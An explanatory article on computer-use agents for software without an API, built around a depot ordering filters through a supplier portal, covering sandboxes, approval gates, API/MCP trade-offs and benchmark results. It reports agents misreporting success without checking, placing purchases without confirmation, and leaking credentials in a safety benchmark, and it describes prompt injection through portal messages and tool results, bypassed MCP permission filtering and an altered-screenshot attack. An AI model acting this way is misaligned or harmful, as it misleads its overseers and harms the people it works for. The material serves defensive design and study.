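# Computer-use agents for software without an API: sandboxes, approval gates and readiness for production

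## What is a computer-use agent, and what do a sandbox and an approval gate add?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a program through its graphical interface. It works in a loop, receiving a view of the screen and responding with clicks, keystrokes or code. Developers use such agents mostly for software without an API (application programming interface), a set of named operations with defined arguments that other programs can call. Much useful software has no API, including the third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows mentioned in OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), a worked example for developers.

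A repair depot, for example, buys hydraulic filters from a supplier that takes orders only through a web portal. Every Monday a clerk signs in, searches for the item number, types 40 in the quantity field, picks a delivery date, reads the total and presses "Place order". The supplier offers no API, so the depot's stock system cannot send the order itself. The supplier also has no server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers a model tools with declared names and arguments. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, recommends choosing an MCP server for data access and repeatable operations when one is available. Since the supplier has none, either the clerk or an agent must enter the order in the portal.

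If the depot chooses the agent, it has to decide what the agent can access while it works and who gives final approval before it spends the depot's money. A sandbox limits the agent's access, and an approval gate holds spending until it is approved. Both depend on how the agent's loop works.

### The agent's loop

The clerk's instruction is the task: order 40 of this filter, for delivery on Friday. The harness, which is the application code around the model, sends the task to the model along with a screenshot of the portal. (In some set-ups the model's first reply is a request for that screenshot.) The model answers with a requested action. In the format of OpenAI's current guide to computer use, a request to fill in the quantity would look like this:

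```json
[
  { "type": "click", "button": "left", "x": 405, "y": 157 },
  { "type": "type", "text": "40" }
]
```

So far the model has only produced two lines of data, and nothing has happened in the portal. The lines describe a left click 405 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 157 from the top, then two typed characters. Such a call has the status "completed", but OpenAI explains that this means only that the request has been written and that "your application still needs to execute it". The harness turns the data into real input, for instance with Playwright, a software library that controls web browsers. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which requests the next action. The cycle stops when a reply contains no further action or when the harness reaches a limit set by the developer.

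Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes the same cycle under the name "agent loop". Google's version for its Gemini models adds an "intent" to each action, a sentence giving the model's reason for it. The model's reply may also include a safety decision that classes the action as allowed, in need of the user's confirmation, or blocked. The developer's code still has to hold back actions that are blocked or awaiting confirmation.

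The model often requests several actions in one reply. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions depend on earlier ones. This doesn't catch a click that lands on the wrong field, because the harness performed the click as requested and so registers no failure. The "40" then goes into the postcode field, and the model can notice the mistake only by checking the next screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to examine the screen after every step.

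Because the model can only request actions, the harness can refuse them. OpenAI's guide gives a small example using a fictional parcel-pickup page, where one control reveals the locker number. The code around the model permits only screenshots and left clicks. Before a click, it looks up the rectangle that the control occupies on the page and rejects any coordinates outside it. It repeats this check immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed. It also blocks the page's network requests, allows at most six requests to the model, and reads the page itself before reporting success. These rules still apply even if the model misreads the page or is tricked. The depot could add a similar rule that makes any click inside the "Place order" rectangle wait for a person's approval.

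The alternative is to rely on the model to request confirmation. OpenAI trained Operator, its browser agent of early 2025, to do this before it finalised actions such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 test tasks, it did so in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. Newer models may do better. But for a weekly order, even a small share of unconfirmed purchases is hard to justify when a rule in the harness can hold every purchase for approval, provided the harness can recognise purchases reliably.

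### Three ways of driving an interface

How easily the harness can recognise a purchase depends on the form of the model's request, and there are three forms in use.

Screen coordinates, as in the example above, are the most general method. They need only a picture, so they work in an old desktop program or a remote-desktop window as well as on a web page. However, a coordinate is valid only for one screenshot at one size. Google's models give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the harness converts: x = 450 on a screen 1,440 pixels wide becomes 450/1000 × 1440 = 648. Claude's coordinates count pixels in the screenshot it received, so a harness that shrank the picture first has to scale them back up. According to Anthropic, when clicks are consistently off in one direction, the usual cause is a missing conversion. Clicks can also miss if a notice at the top of the portal pushes the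 form down after the screenshot is taken. A coordinate also doesn't identify what is at that position. The parcel example avoids this problem by getting the control's location from the browser, which is harder in a program that doesn't expose such information.

The second way is to name an element of the page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* works largely from the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen elements that a browser or operating system provides for assistive software such as screen readers. The harness sends this description to the model as text. The portal's form might appear as a text box "Quantity" with the reference `ref_3` and a button "Place order" with the reference `ref_4`. The model requests a click on `ref_4`, and the harness finds the button's current position. The reference still works if the layout shifts, but it expires when the tab moves to another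 page or the page changes materially. Anthropic says that reading the tree of a typical page often costs less than sending a screenshot. It recommends references where the tree is usable, and coordinates for what the tree leaves out (interfaces drawn on a canvas, remote desktops, and some embedded frames). References also make it simple for the depot to write a rule that holds any click on "Place order", because the request points to a labelled button. The rule still relies on the supplier having labelled the button accurately.

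In the third way, the model writes a short program, either in Python with PyAutoGUI, a library that controls mouse and keyboard, or in JavaScript with Playwright. The harness runs the program in an isolated environment and returns its output, including any screenshots. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model and keeps the structured click-and-type tool as an alternative. The script still operates the portal's buttons and fields, which it may address by position or by element, so it is not a substitute for an API. But it allows more to happen in one exchange. For example, a single script could enter fifteen order lines in a loop and check each value before it returns a screenshot.

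This also makes scripts harder to police. In its integration recipes, OpenAI points out that a single script can perform many actions, and tells developers to enforce permissions in the functions the script calls and in the environment that runs it. Its sample code has a person approve each script before it runs, which OpenAI describes as a conservative demonstration; a production system needs rules for particular actions. OpenAI also advises comparing tool designs on task success, time, model turns, recovery from surprises, and adherence to the permission rules. So the recommendation for one model is a reasonable starting point, but the depot would still have to test it on its own portal.

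### What "bounded" means

A bounded agent is one with limits on its reach, its steps, its time and its cost.

A sandbox is an isolated browser, container (a walled-off software environment on a shared machine) or virtual machine (a simulated computer) that restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can use. The depot might give its agent a fresh browser that can open only the supplier's site. The list of permitted sites, programs or actions is called an allowlist, and the sandbox blocks everything else. Not every computer-use product isolates the agent automatically. Anthropic warns users of its coding tool Claude Code that computer use there runs on their actual desktop, with access to the apps they approve.

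The main reason to limit what the agent can reach is prompt injection, in which text or images in content the agent reads are meant to make it follow someone other than its user. For example, somebody could write in the supplier portal's message box that customers must now upload their price lists to a different address. A clerk would probably find this odd. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such instructions and runs classifiers to look for them, but warns that in some circumstances Claude still follows commands in content even when they conflict with the user's. If the sandbox can open only the supplier's site, the upload fails even if the model follows the instruction.

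Step limits are easy to set. Anthropic's sample loop stops after 10 rounds and OpenAI's after 20. The Daytona example, in which an agent fills in a long conference registration form, allows 50, a limit described there as generous. Time limits need more care. OpenAI's sample code stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds, but the script may keep running, so the environment that runs it has to enforce the deadline.

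A limit on steps also limits cost, which can grow faster than the number of steps. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which vendors bill. Its sample harness resends the whole conversation each round, including old screenshots. If each round adds one screenshot of 1,500 tokens, twenty rounds use 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 315,000 tokens for screenshots alone, before any pruning or discount for cached input. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples that total.

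### What "human-gated" means

A sandbox will not stop an agent from ordering 400 filters instead of 40, because the portal is on the allowlist and the agent is meant to place orders. An approval gate lets a person catch such mistakes. It is a point at which the harness withholds an action until an authorised person, the reviewer, approves it. The gate applies to consequential actions, those whose effect on money, data, access or other people is significant or hard to undo. Pressing "Place order" is consequential, but typing 40 in a quantity field is not, since the clerk can correct it.

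"Human-gated" therefore means that a person approves chosen actions and the agent works alone in between. OpenAI writes, "The model's request to act is not user permission," and advises developers to let the agent finish the safe part of the work and pause immediately before the risky step. At the depot, the agent would sign in, find the filter and fill in the form without interruption. The harness would then hold the last click and show the reviewer the item, quantity, delivery date and total. If the reviewer declines, the harness does not carry out the click.

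Another arrangement is for the user to supervise every click. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. That may suit an occasional delicate task, but a clerk who has to watch the agent enter forty keystrokes gains little over typing them.

Two variations on the approval gate are the hand-off and pre-approval. In a hand-off, the person takes control of the session and performs the step. OpenAI requires this for the final step of changing a password. With pre-approval, the user's original instruction permits a specific action, so the agent doesn't need to ask again. OpenAI accepts this for logging in to a site that the user asked the agent to visit.

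Approval also doesn't show whether the order went through as approved. That requires an outcome check, which tests the result saved in the application independently of the agent's own report. The Daytona run ended with the word "DONE" from the model, and OpenAI suggests comparing the submitted form with the original data to turn the demonstration into a proper test. For the depot, the equivalent is to open the portal's order history and check the quantity there.

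### From a 2024 beta to the tools of 2026

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States; *Introducing Operator* (2025) presents it as an agent with its own browser. OpenAI had trained the model behind it to use buttons, menus and text fields as people do, without APIs specific to an operating system or the web (*Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). On 17 July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode", and Google's first computer-use model has October 2025 in its name. Anthropic's tool was still in beta in September 2025, and the company already advised running it in a dedicated virtual machine or container, keeping it away from sensitive data, restricting it to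 an allowlist of domains, and having a person confirm decisions with real consequences. The tool became generally available in August 2026, together with a new browser tool; Mboizi (2026) reported the release on 21 August in *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage*. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API, and the Files* gives the example of an agent that files claims in an insurer's web portal. OpenAI now also offers developers computer use as a built-in tool. Google still labels its own a preview and recommends against using it for critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where a serious error could not be corrected.

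## Why use an API or MCP connection where one exists?

Suppose the depot's supplier did offer an API. The agent could then place Monday's order with one request, which might look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "create_order",
  "arguments": {
    "item": "HF-2207",
    "quantity": 40,
    "delivery_date": "2026-10-16",
    "idempotency_key": "filters-2026-10-12"
  }
}
```

The supplier's system would reply with data too: an order number, the quantity it recorded, the total and a status. In the portal, the same order takes a series of clicks and screenshots.

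An MCP server could offer the same operation as a tool. The agent's software gets the list of tools when it connects and receives results in a standard form, as in *MCPWorld* (2025), a test environment for agents that use APIs, screens or both. An MCP server is often a thin layer over an existing API, so most of what follows applies to both MCP and APIs.

### What the call adds

A misplaced click in the portal can put the "40" in the postcode field. An API or MCP request puts the value in an argument named `quantity`, and a server that checks its inputs will reject any value that isn't a whole number. A mistaken request for 400 filters instead of 40 would still pass, so the depot needs its approval gate with either method.

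An API or MCP call also takes fewer exchanges with the model. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of installing a VS Code extension, which takes at least four actions on the screen but only one call to an MCP tool. The time saved can be more than proportional to the number of steps saved, because later steps can be slower. *OSWorld-Gold*, a study of how long agents take over desktop tasks, reports that steps late in a task can take three times as long as steps at the start.

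The remaining advantages depend on what the API's designer built.

For example, if the filter is out of stock, a good API returns an error code that the harness can act on, whereas the portal may show a line of red text below the visible part of the page. But a poor API might accept the order, then cancel it by email an hour later.

An API credential can also have narrower permissions than a portal login. The supplier could issue one that creates orders but can't change the delivery address or payment details, while a clerk's portal login probably allows all three. Some APIs offer only a single key with the powers of the whole account, in which case the depot doesn't get this benefit.

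A system may also carry out an action without its response reaching the agent, a case that *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows for. If the agent assumes the order was refused and tries again, the depot may receive 80 filters. The `idempotency_key` in the request above prevents this by labelling one intended order. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the first result instead of creating another order. This works only if the supplier's server supports the key. In the portal, the agent would have to check the order history before clicking again.

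The last advantage is that the harness can log each request and reply as text, so an auditor could search a year of orders for any quantity above 100. Working through the portal leaves screenshots and coordinates, which somebody has to interpret. The depot can keep its own log whatever the supplier does, but only the supplier can record which credential created each order in its own system.

### Claude Code's order of preference

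Anthropic designed Claude Code to use structured connections before controlling the screen. According to *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude first uses an MCP server if the user has one for the service. If the task is a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), Claude runs it with Bash. For browser work, it uses the Claude in Chrome extension if the user has set that up. It controls the screen only when none of these applies, because screen control is "the broadest and slowest" method and Claude tries the most precise tool first. Screen control is therefore reserved for native apps, simulators and tools without an API.

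An MCP server can provide screen control instead of a structured connection. For example, an agent that uses Claude Code's built-in `computer-use` MCP server still clicks on pixels. Before preferring an MCP server, the depot should check whether its tools perform operations such as "create order" or only move a mouse.

### Experiments that hold the task constant

This vendor advice needs testing. Researchers have studied agents that use websites through APIs since at least 2024, when Song and colleagues published *Beyond Browsing*. But separate studies of screen agents and API agents are hard to compare. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI vs. CLI* that such studies differ in their applications, starting conditions, checks and permitted actions as well as in the interface. Several teams have since given agents the same tasks through different interfaces.

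Jia and colleagues tested models on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks on a real operating system. The models worked first with mouse and keyboard alone, then with the option of calling MCP tools at any step. The 158 tools covered seven applications, and the researchers averaged three runs of each set-up. With a limit of 50 steps, adding the tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate from 40.1% to 43.3% and cut its average number of steps from 24.7 to 20.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose much more, from 13.3% to 27.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's barely improved, from 13.9% to 14.8%, and it took more steps with the tools than without them.

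These results probably overstate how useful such tools would be in practice. The team made some of the tools by having OpenAI's o3 model write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, then packaging the 72 working solutions. Reviewers later removed tools that suited only one task, but the remaining tools still fit the benchmark better than a typical vendor's server would fit a customer's work.

Jia and colleagues also describe the models' use of tools as low, at 36.3% for the best one. This figure is not the share of tasks in which the model used a tool.

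The measure counts only tasks where the agent both succeeded and made the expected choice between tool and screen, so it cannot exceed the success rate. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, so it made the expected choice in about 84% of its successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled more clearly when it was offered all 158 tools at once instead of only those for the current application. With a limit of 15 steps, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

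In that experiment, the agents could always fall back on the screen. Zhou and colleagues tested the two methods separately on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. One group of agents could only click and type. The other used a command-line interface (CLI), which accepts text commands, and could change results only with a set of commands prepared for each application. Both groups had the same goals and starting files, and the same automatic test checked the final state. The rates below are the percentages of tasks that passed every check.

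| Model | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% in 456 s | 24.3% in 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% in 346 s | 24.3% in 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% in 245 s | 25.2% in 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% in 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, commands repaired | not tested | 69.3% in 163 s |

All three models tested on both the screen and the command line did about twice as well or better on the screen. The main reason was that the commands were incomplete. They could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks, and when Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed command-line runs, they traced 93.8% to missing or faulty commands. Some commands didn't do what their documentation described.

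The team then repaired the commands, and GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the tests themselves to find what was missing, so they treat 69.3% as an upper bound. Even after the repairs, the command-line agent passed only 35.3% of web tasks, against 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

Two of the tasks show how much depends on coverage. In the diagram editor draw.io, command-line agents created a four-page diagram directly, while screen agents ran out of steps partway through. In the audio editor Audacity, every screen agent added four chapter labels to a recording and every command-line agent failed. The depot therefore can't rely on an API until somebody has checked that it can place this particular order.

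*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a less controlled comparison on 343 tasks, in which the command-line agent could also write its own scripts. GPT-5.4 using the screen succeeded on 75.2% of them in an average of 288 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the command line succeeded on 67.2% in 141 seconds. The agents used different models, so the differences in success and speed may not be due to the interface. These results also aren't independent support for the study by Zhou and colleagues, which took its initial tasks from OpenComputer.

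The result reverses when the tasks suit commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes 45 phone tasks chosen to suit them, such as filtering by several conditions or finding the top few items in a long list. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, by an average of 27 to 47 percentage points, and took about half as many steps. These results show which work suits commands, but not how common that work is.

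The most recent evidence comes from agents that could mix the two methods freely. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, covers 1,496 runs with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When the same model worked in the same field, its successful and failed runs had similar shares of screen actions and commands, with every median difference within five percentage points. However, the agents chose the method themselves, so a task's difficulty may have influenced both the choice and the outcome.

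Much of this research also uses open-source programs. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OSWorld runs entirely on the Ubuntu operating system with software such as LibreOffice, while most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office. A customer's order portal is even less like the software in OSWorld.

### Where the 45-times figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that computer use costs 45 times as much as an API comes from a test closer to the depot's situation, which Reflex describes in *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Reflex has published the code, but it has an interest in the result because it sells a framework for building web applications, including a plugin that generates API endpoints (addresses that other programs can call) from an application's interface.

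The test application was an admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. Each agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of his pending reviews, and mark his most recent open order as delivered. One agent operated the application through its screen using browser-use, an open-source tool for controlling browsers. The other called functions in the same application. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, according to the code's documentation, Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*.

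With the same short instruction, the API agent finished in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on because it didn't look further down the page for the other three. Reflex then wrote the screen agent a 14-step walkthrough naming the menus and fields to use, and with it the agent completed the task in all three runs.

The screen agent used an average of 550,976 input tokens over those three runs, 45.3 times the API agent's average of 12,151 over five runs. The screen agent took about 17 minutes and the API agent took 20 seconds.

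The figure is a ratio of input tokens and excludes cached input, which the model had already processed and vendors usually bill at a discount. The screen agent read another 529,176 cached tokens per run on average. Counting them would raise the ratio of tokens processed to about 89, while the cost ratio would depend on the discount. The screen runs ranged from 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens. Reflex warns against drawing general conclusions from one task and so few runs, and adds that its staff hand-wrote the tools the API agent used to call the application.

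In *Computer Use vs Structured APIs*, a post for the API software vendor Apidog, Innocent (2026) soon repeated the claim without these qualifications. Innocent calls the figure "real, repeatable" and applies it to APIs in general, but publishes no test that readers could check.

Other measurements suggest that the gap varies widely. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and in *OpenComputer*, the best screen agent took 2 to 2.5 times as long as the best command-line agent, compared with about 50 times as long in Reflex's test. These figures compare running time rather than token counts, and the models differed, but they give no reason to expect a constant ratio.

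The cost of a screen agent can also fall if the agent takes fewer steps, for example by writing a script to fill in fifteen order lines at once, or by reading the accessibility tree instead of scrolling through screenshots. Reflex's argument that better models won't reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it, therefore applies only to agents that take a screenshot after every click. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that the software company Asana cut the estimated model cost of its browser agent by a factor of 76, to an average of $0.47 per run. This is a vendor's customer story about internal tests, and a large reduction is easier to achieve from a wasteful starting point, but the saving is still larger than the gap that Reflex measured.

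For a weekly order, the ratio hardly matters. At $0.47 per run, 52 orders would cost the depot about $24 a year, which wouldn't pay for one day of a programmer's time. The missed reviews are a better reason to prefer the API. The screen agent missed three quarters of them and had no indication that its list was incomplete, whereas the API agent received the full set.

Reflex's walkthrough fixed this in one application, but Zhou and colleagues found that written instructions don't generally make up for the difficulty of a screen. When they gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 screen tasks, its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

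### When the screen is the better choice

The strongest reason to use the screen is that it usually offers everything a human user needs, while an API offers what its developers had time to expose. A supplier's API might return prices and stock but have no operation for choosing a delivery slot. The graphical interface also fills in details that a caller has to know. Zhou and colleagues describe command-line agents that created the right objects but gave them the wrong names or identifiers. The application's menus would have supplied the correct ones by default.

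A supplier may offer an API only in a more expensive plan, or may not intend to build one. Reflex's *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* lists the work needed to build an API or MCP server for a single internal application. A company must define the tools, write functions that copy the application's existing logic, manage sign-in and permissions separately, and test the result apart from the interface. A company with 15 or 100 applications would have to repeat this for each one and then keep up with every update. Reflex sells a way to avoid this work, so it has reason to stress it, but it also accepts that screen agents remain the right tool for software the customer can't modify.

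Some jobs involve testing the interface itself. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to click through an app's sign-up process, or to resize a window until the bottom of a settings panel disappears and then fix the fault. An API call couldn't reveal that the "Save" button was off the screen, though it could confirm that the settings were saved.

### Risks that come with MCP servers

Anyone who uses an MCP server has to trust its code. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, classes third-party servers as supply-chain dependencies, which an organisation must vet and control like any other outside component. If the depot installed a stranger's server to reach its supplier, the stranger's code would handle the depot's orders.

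An MCP server often holds an access token, a credential for the service behind it. If the token covers the whole account, an agent that has been tricked can misuse all of it, and faster than by clicking. The depot would be safer with a token that can only create orders and read their status.

The server has to check permission on every call, as well as leaving forbidden tools off the list it shows the agent. Zhu and Wang cite work by Li and colleagues in which a scripted client could get around such filtering. MCP's authorisation rules cover web requests and the scope of individual operations, but they don't tie a permission to the current state of the application. If the depot's reviewer approves an order at €1,140 and the price then rises to €1,900, those rules won't stop the call. The harness has to check the price again, or the API has to accept a maximum total as an argument.

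Structured output can also carry prompt injection. Even if a tool returns the supplier's messages as labelled data, the text inside them is still whatever somebody typed. Soldani lists tool results alongside web pages as untrusted input that can contain instructions to the agent. The depot can reduce this risk by having the tool return only the fields the agent needs, such as the order number and status, and no free text.

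Too many tools can lower an agent's success rate even without an attacker, as happened when Gemini had all 158 tools. A depot that needs two operations should connect only those two.

### Mixed designs and a rule for choosing

Many applications have an API that covers only part of the work, so an agent can use both the API and the screen. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model (9 billion parameters) to switch between the two. They steered it towards using commands for batch work and precise changes, and the screen for anything that depends on layout or on what the interface currently shows. On OSWorld, its success rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than with the screen alone, and it used 57% fewer steps and 44% fewer tokens. However, the training included OSWorld's applications, so a model without this training may gain less in an unfamiliar program.

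The depot would probably benefit most from reading by API and writing by screen. Suppose the supplier's API provides prices, stock and order history but can't create orders. The agent would look up the price and stock with two calls, fill in the portal's form, and stop at the approval gate. After the reviewer approves the order and the harness clicks "Place order", the harness can check the outcome by fetching the new order through the API and comparing its quantity with the approved 40.

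An agent could also work the other way round, creating fifteen order lines by API and then opening the portal to see whether the deliveries clash on a calendar that the API doesn't expose. The portal may still show the old data. Shi and colleagues had to add software that refreshed the screen after changes made by command, and the depot's harness should likewise reload the page before it takes a screenshot. In either arrangement, the same approval rule has to cover both the API and the portal, or an agent that can't click "Place order" could call `create_order` instead.

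The choice then comes down to a few checks, in this order:

1. If the purpose is to test or inspect the interface, use the screen.
2. If an API or MCP server covers the exact operation, use it, provided that its credential is narrow enough and the depot has tested what happens when a request arrives twice.
3. If it covers only part of the work, use it for that part and the screen for the rest. Where it can read the saved result, use it for the outcome check even if the agent does everything else on the screen.
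4. If no connection exists and the organisation controls the application, build one when the task is frequent or when a missed item would be costly.
5. Otherwise use the screen, with a sandbox around it and an approval gate before any consequential action.

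## What goes wrong when an agent works through a screen, and how often?

Computer-use agents sometimes click in the wrong place, but they more often fail through poor judgement. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found the agent at fault in 122. When they traced each failure to the earliest mistake that caused it, poor planning and poor checking accounted for more failures than misplaced clicks and other errors of execution.

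### Clicking the wrong element

The model usually chooses where to click from a screenshot, and on a crowded page two targets may be only a few pixels apart. The portal might list filter HF-2207 directly above HF-2270, each with its own "Add" button. A click meant for HF-2207 that lands slightly too low adds HF-2270 to the basket instead. The agent then enters the right quantity, date and address for the wrong part, and no step looks like an error.

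A general rule about clicks can't catch this, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*).

The claim that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target is probably a mistake. It appears in *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which cites Jia and colleagues. But the main results of Jia and colleagues are task completion rates, not rates of missed clicks. In their tests, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of tasks and failed the other 56.7%. A task can fail even if every click lands on target, and an agent that missed with more than half its clicks would rarely finish a task.

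Tests of pointing alone give a better idea of how often models miss their target. ScreenSpot-Pro asks a model to locate a named control in a screenshot of professional software, where the icons are small and close together. The best model that Liu and colleagues list found 43.6% of the controls. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones point much better. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) reports that agents carry out individual actions well and fail mainly for other reasons.

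Liu and colleagues study how even a rare wrong click can do serious damage. The paper's title adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is misled into misusing its legitimate powers. In the visual version, the model selects one button but the harness presses another. This can happen if the model got the button's position wrong, the screen changed after the screenshot, or compromised software altered the screenshot before the model received it.

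To demonstrate the last of these, the researchers altered a screenshot of a security dashboard so that a routine button appeared where an administrator's button really was. A script then clicked that spot, which opened the dialog for resetting credentials. Because no model took part, the demonstration shows what would happen if a model trusted the altered screenshot, but not how often a model would trust it.

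The study also tests a defence that works outside the model. Before the harness clicks, a small classifier crops the screenshot around the target and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls. It also compares the model's stated reason for the click with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. If either comparison indicates danger, the harness doesn't click. The two comparisons take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, far less than the model needs to choose the click.

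Liu and colleagues tested the check on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. In its best configuration, it blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. That means it let through about 98 of 780 wrong clicks and stopped about 29 of 260 correct ones. The researchers made up the wrong clicks, so an agent's real mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

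The two comparisons catch different things. In 20 further scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the picture comparison caught none of the dangerous clicks, because the button looks the same whatever the click will do. Comparing the stated reasons sorted all 20 correctly, but this works only when the reason sounds dangerous. If an agent ordering 40 filters doesn't detect that the field contains 400, it will give an innocent reason for pressing the correct button, and the check will allow the click. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check typed content.

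### Acting on a screen that has since changed

A model can take from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds to choose its next action, and the screen may change in the meantime. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 long office and professional tasks, the agent books travel on a site with a drifting promotional pop-up. The agent sees the close button and asks for a click on it, but by then the pop-up has moved. A person can close such a pop-up easily, but the agent misses because it works from still pictures, even though it understands the page just as well.

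Information can also go out of date while the current page stays the same. In a purchasing task from the same benchmark, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to keep following the rules they had read first. The depot would have the same problem if the supplier announced a replacement for HF-2207 after the agent had left the product page, because the order form would look the same as before.

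These cases need different remedies. For a button that moves, the harness can find its position again just before clicking, as OpenAI's parcel example does. For changed information, the agent has to go back and reread its sources before it commits to anything. (An order can also change while a reviewer is considering it, which the approval gate has to deal with.)

### Submitting the same order twice

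If the agent clicks "Place order" and the next screenshot still shows the form, either the click missed or the portal is still processing the order. The harness in *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after each action, so a portal that needed five seconds would look unchanged. Clicking again could then place a duplicate order.

Dong and colleagues put repeated actions that change nothing in a separate category. They distinguish agents that have no other plan from agents that have a workable plan but don't notice that their click had no effect. For the depot, a click that had no effect is harmless, and the expensive case is a click that worked but hasn't yet changed the page. An agent can't distinguish the two from a single screenshot, but it usually can from the order history.

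Being able to undo the agent's work on its own machine doesn't solve this. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's whole workspace, including its files, open programs and windows, so that the agent can return to an earlier state after a bad action. That can recover a deleted document, but it can't withdraw an order that has reached the supplier. It could make a duplicate order more likely, since the restored browser may show the form as it was before the agent sent it. The paper also warns that an agent exploring several routes in parallel copies might submit a form from each, so the system has to control such outside effects separately.

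A benchmark can also miss this failure. A test that checks only whether an order for 40 filters exists would pass an agent that placed the order twice.

### Reporting success that did not happen

An agent usually finishes by reporting that the task is done, but it may not have checked the result, or may have misread it. For example, it could mistake a portal's message "Thank you, your basket has been saved" for an order confirmation.

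One task in *OSWorld 2.0* is an expense claim. The agent reads the rules on account codes, compares the receipts with the bank's records, and submits the report. The submission can go through even if the report contains wrong fields or lacks supporting documents. Across the benchmark, agents spent about a tenth of their activity on verification and less than 7% on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

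More checking by the agent would help only up to a point, because agents sometimes noticed a problem but didn't change their plan. An instruction such as "check your work" therefore doesn't replace a check of the outcome.

### Harm from a harmless instruction

A clerk might ask the agent to send a supplier the depot's delivery instructions. The document also contains the gate code and, at the bottom, somebody's password. The agent sends the file, giving an outside company the password even though the clerk's request was proper and the agent followed it.

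*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 such tasks in which the user's instruction is always innocent. In 159 tasks, the danger comes from something the agent encounters, such as a phishing page (one that imitates a real site to steal passwords) or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent's own work causes the harm, as when it forwards a file that contains credentials. For most tasks, only a harmful outcome counts as unsafe, so entering a password on a phishing page counts but opening the page doesn't. The model GPT-4o judged most of the runs against written descriptions of harm, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts on the two systems the researchers checked.

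Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus on nearly half. The open models averaged more than 90%. The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to 92.7% when GPT-5 divided each task into parts and Claude operated the screen. Ding and colleagues attribute the increase to this arrangement, because the model operating the screen doesn't receive the whole plan, and a part such as "attach this file" looks harmless on its own. They also found that models mostly refuse within the first few steps and usually don't refuse when a danger appears later.

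These percentages are the share of tasks that caused harm in at least one of three runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rate for a single run could therefore be anywhere from 24% (if each of those tasks caused harm in one run) to 73% (if each did in all three). Every task also contained a hazard, which most office tasks don't, and the Claude models date from 2025. The study is good evidence that an innocent instruction offers little protection once a hazard is present, but it doesn't show how often the depot's weekly order will cause harm.

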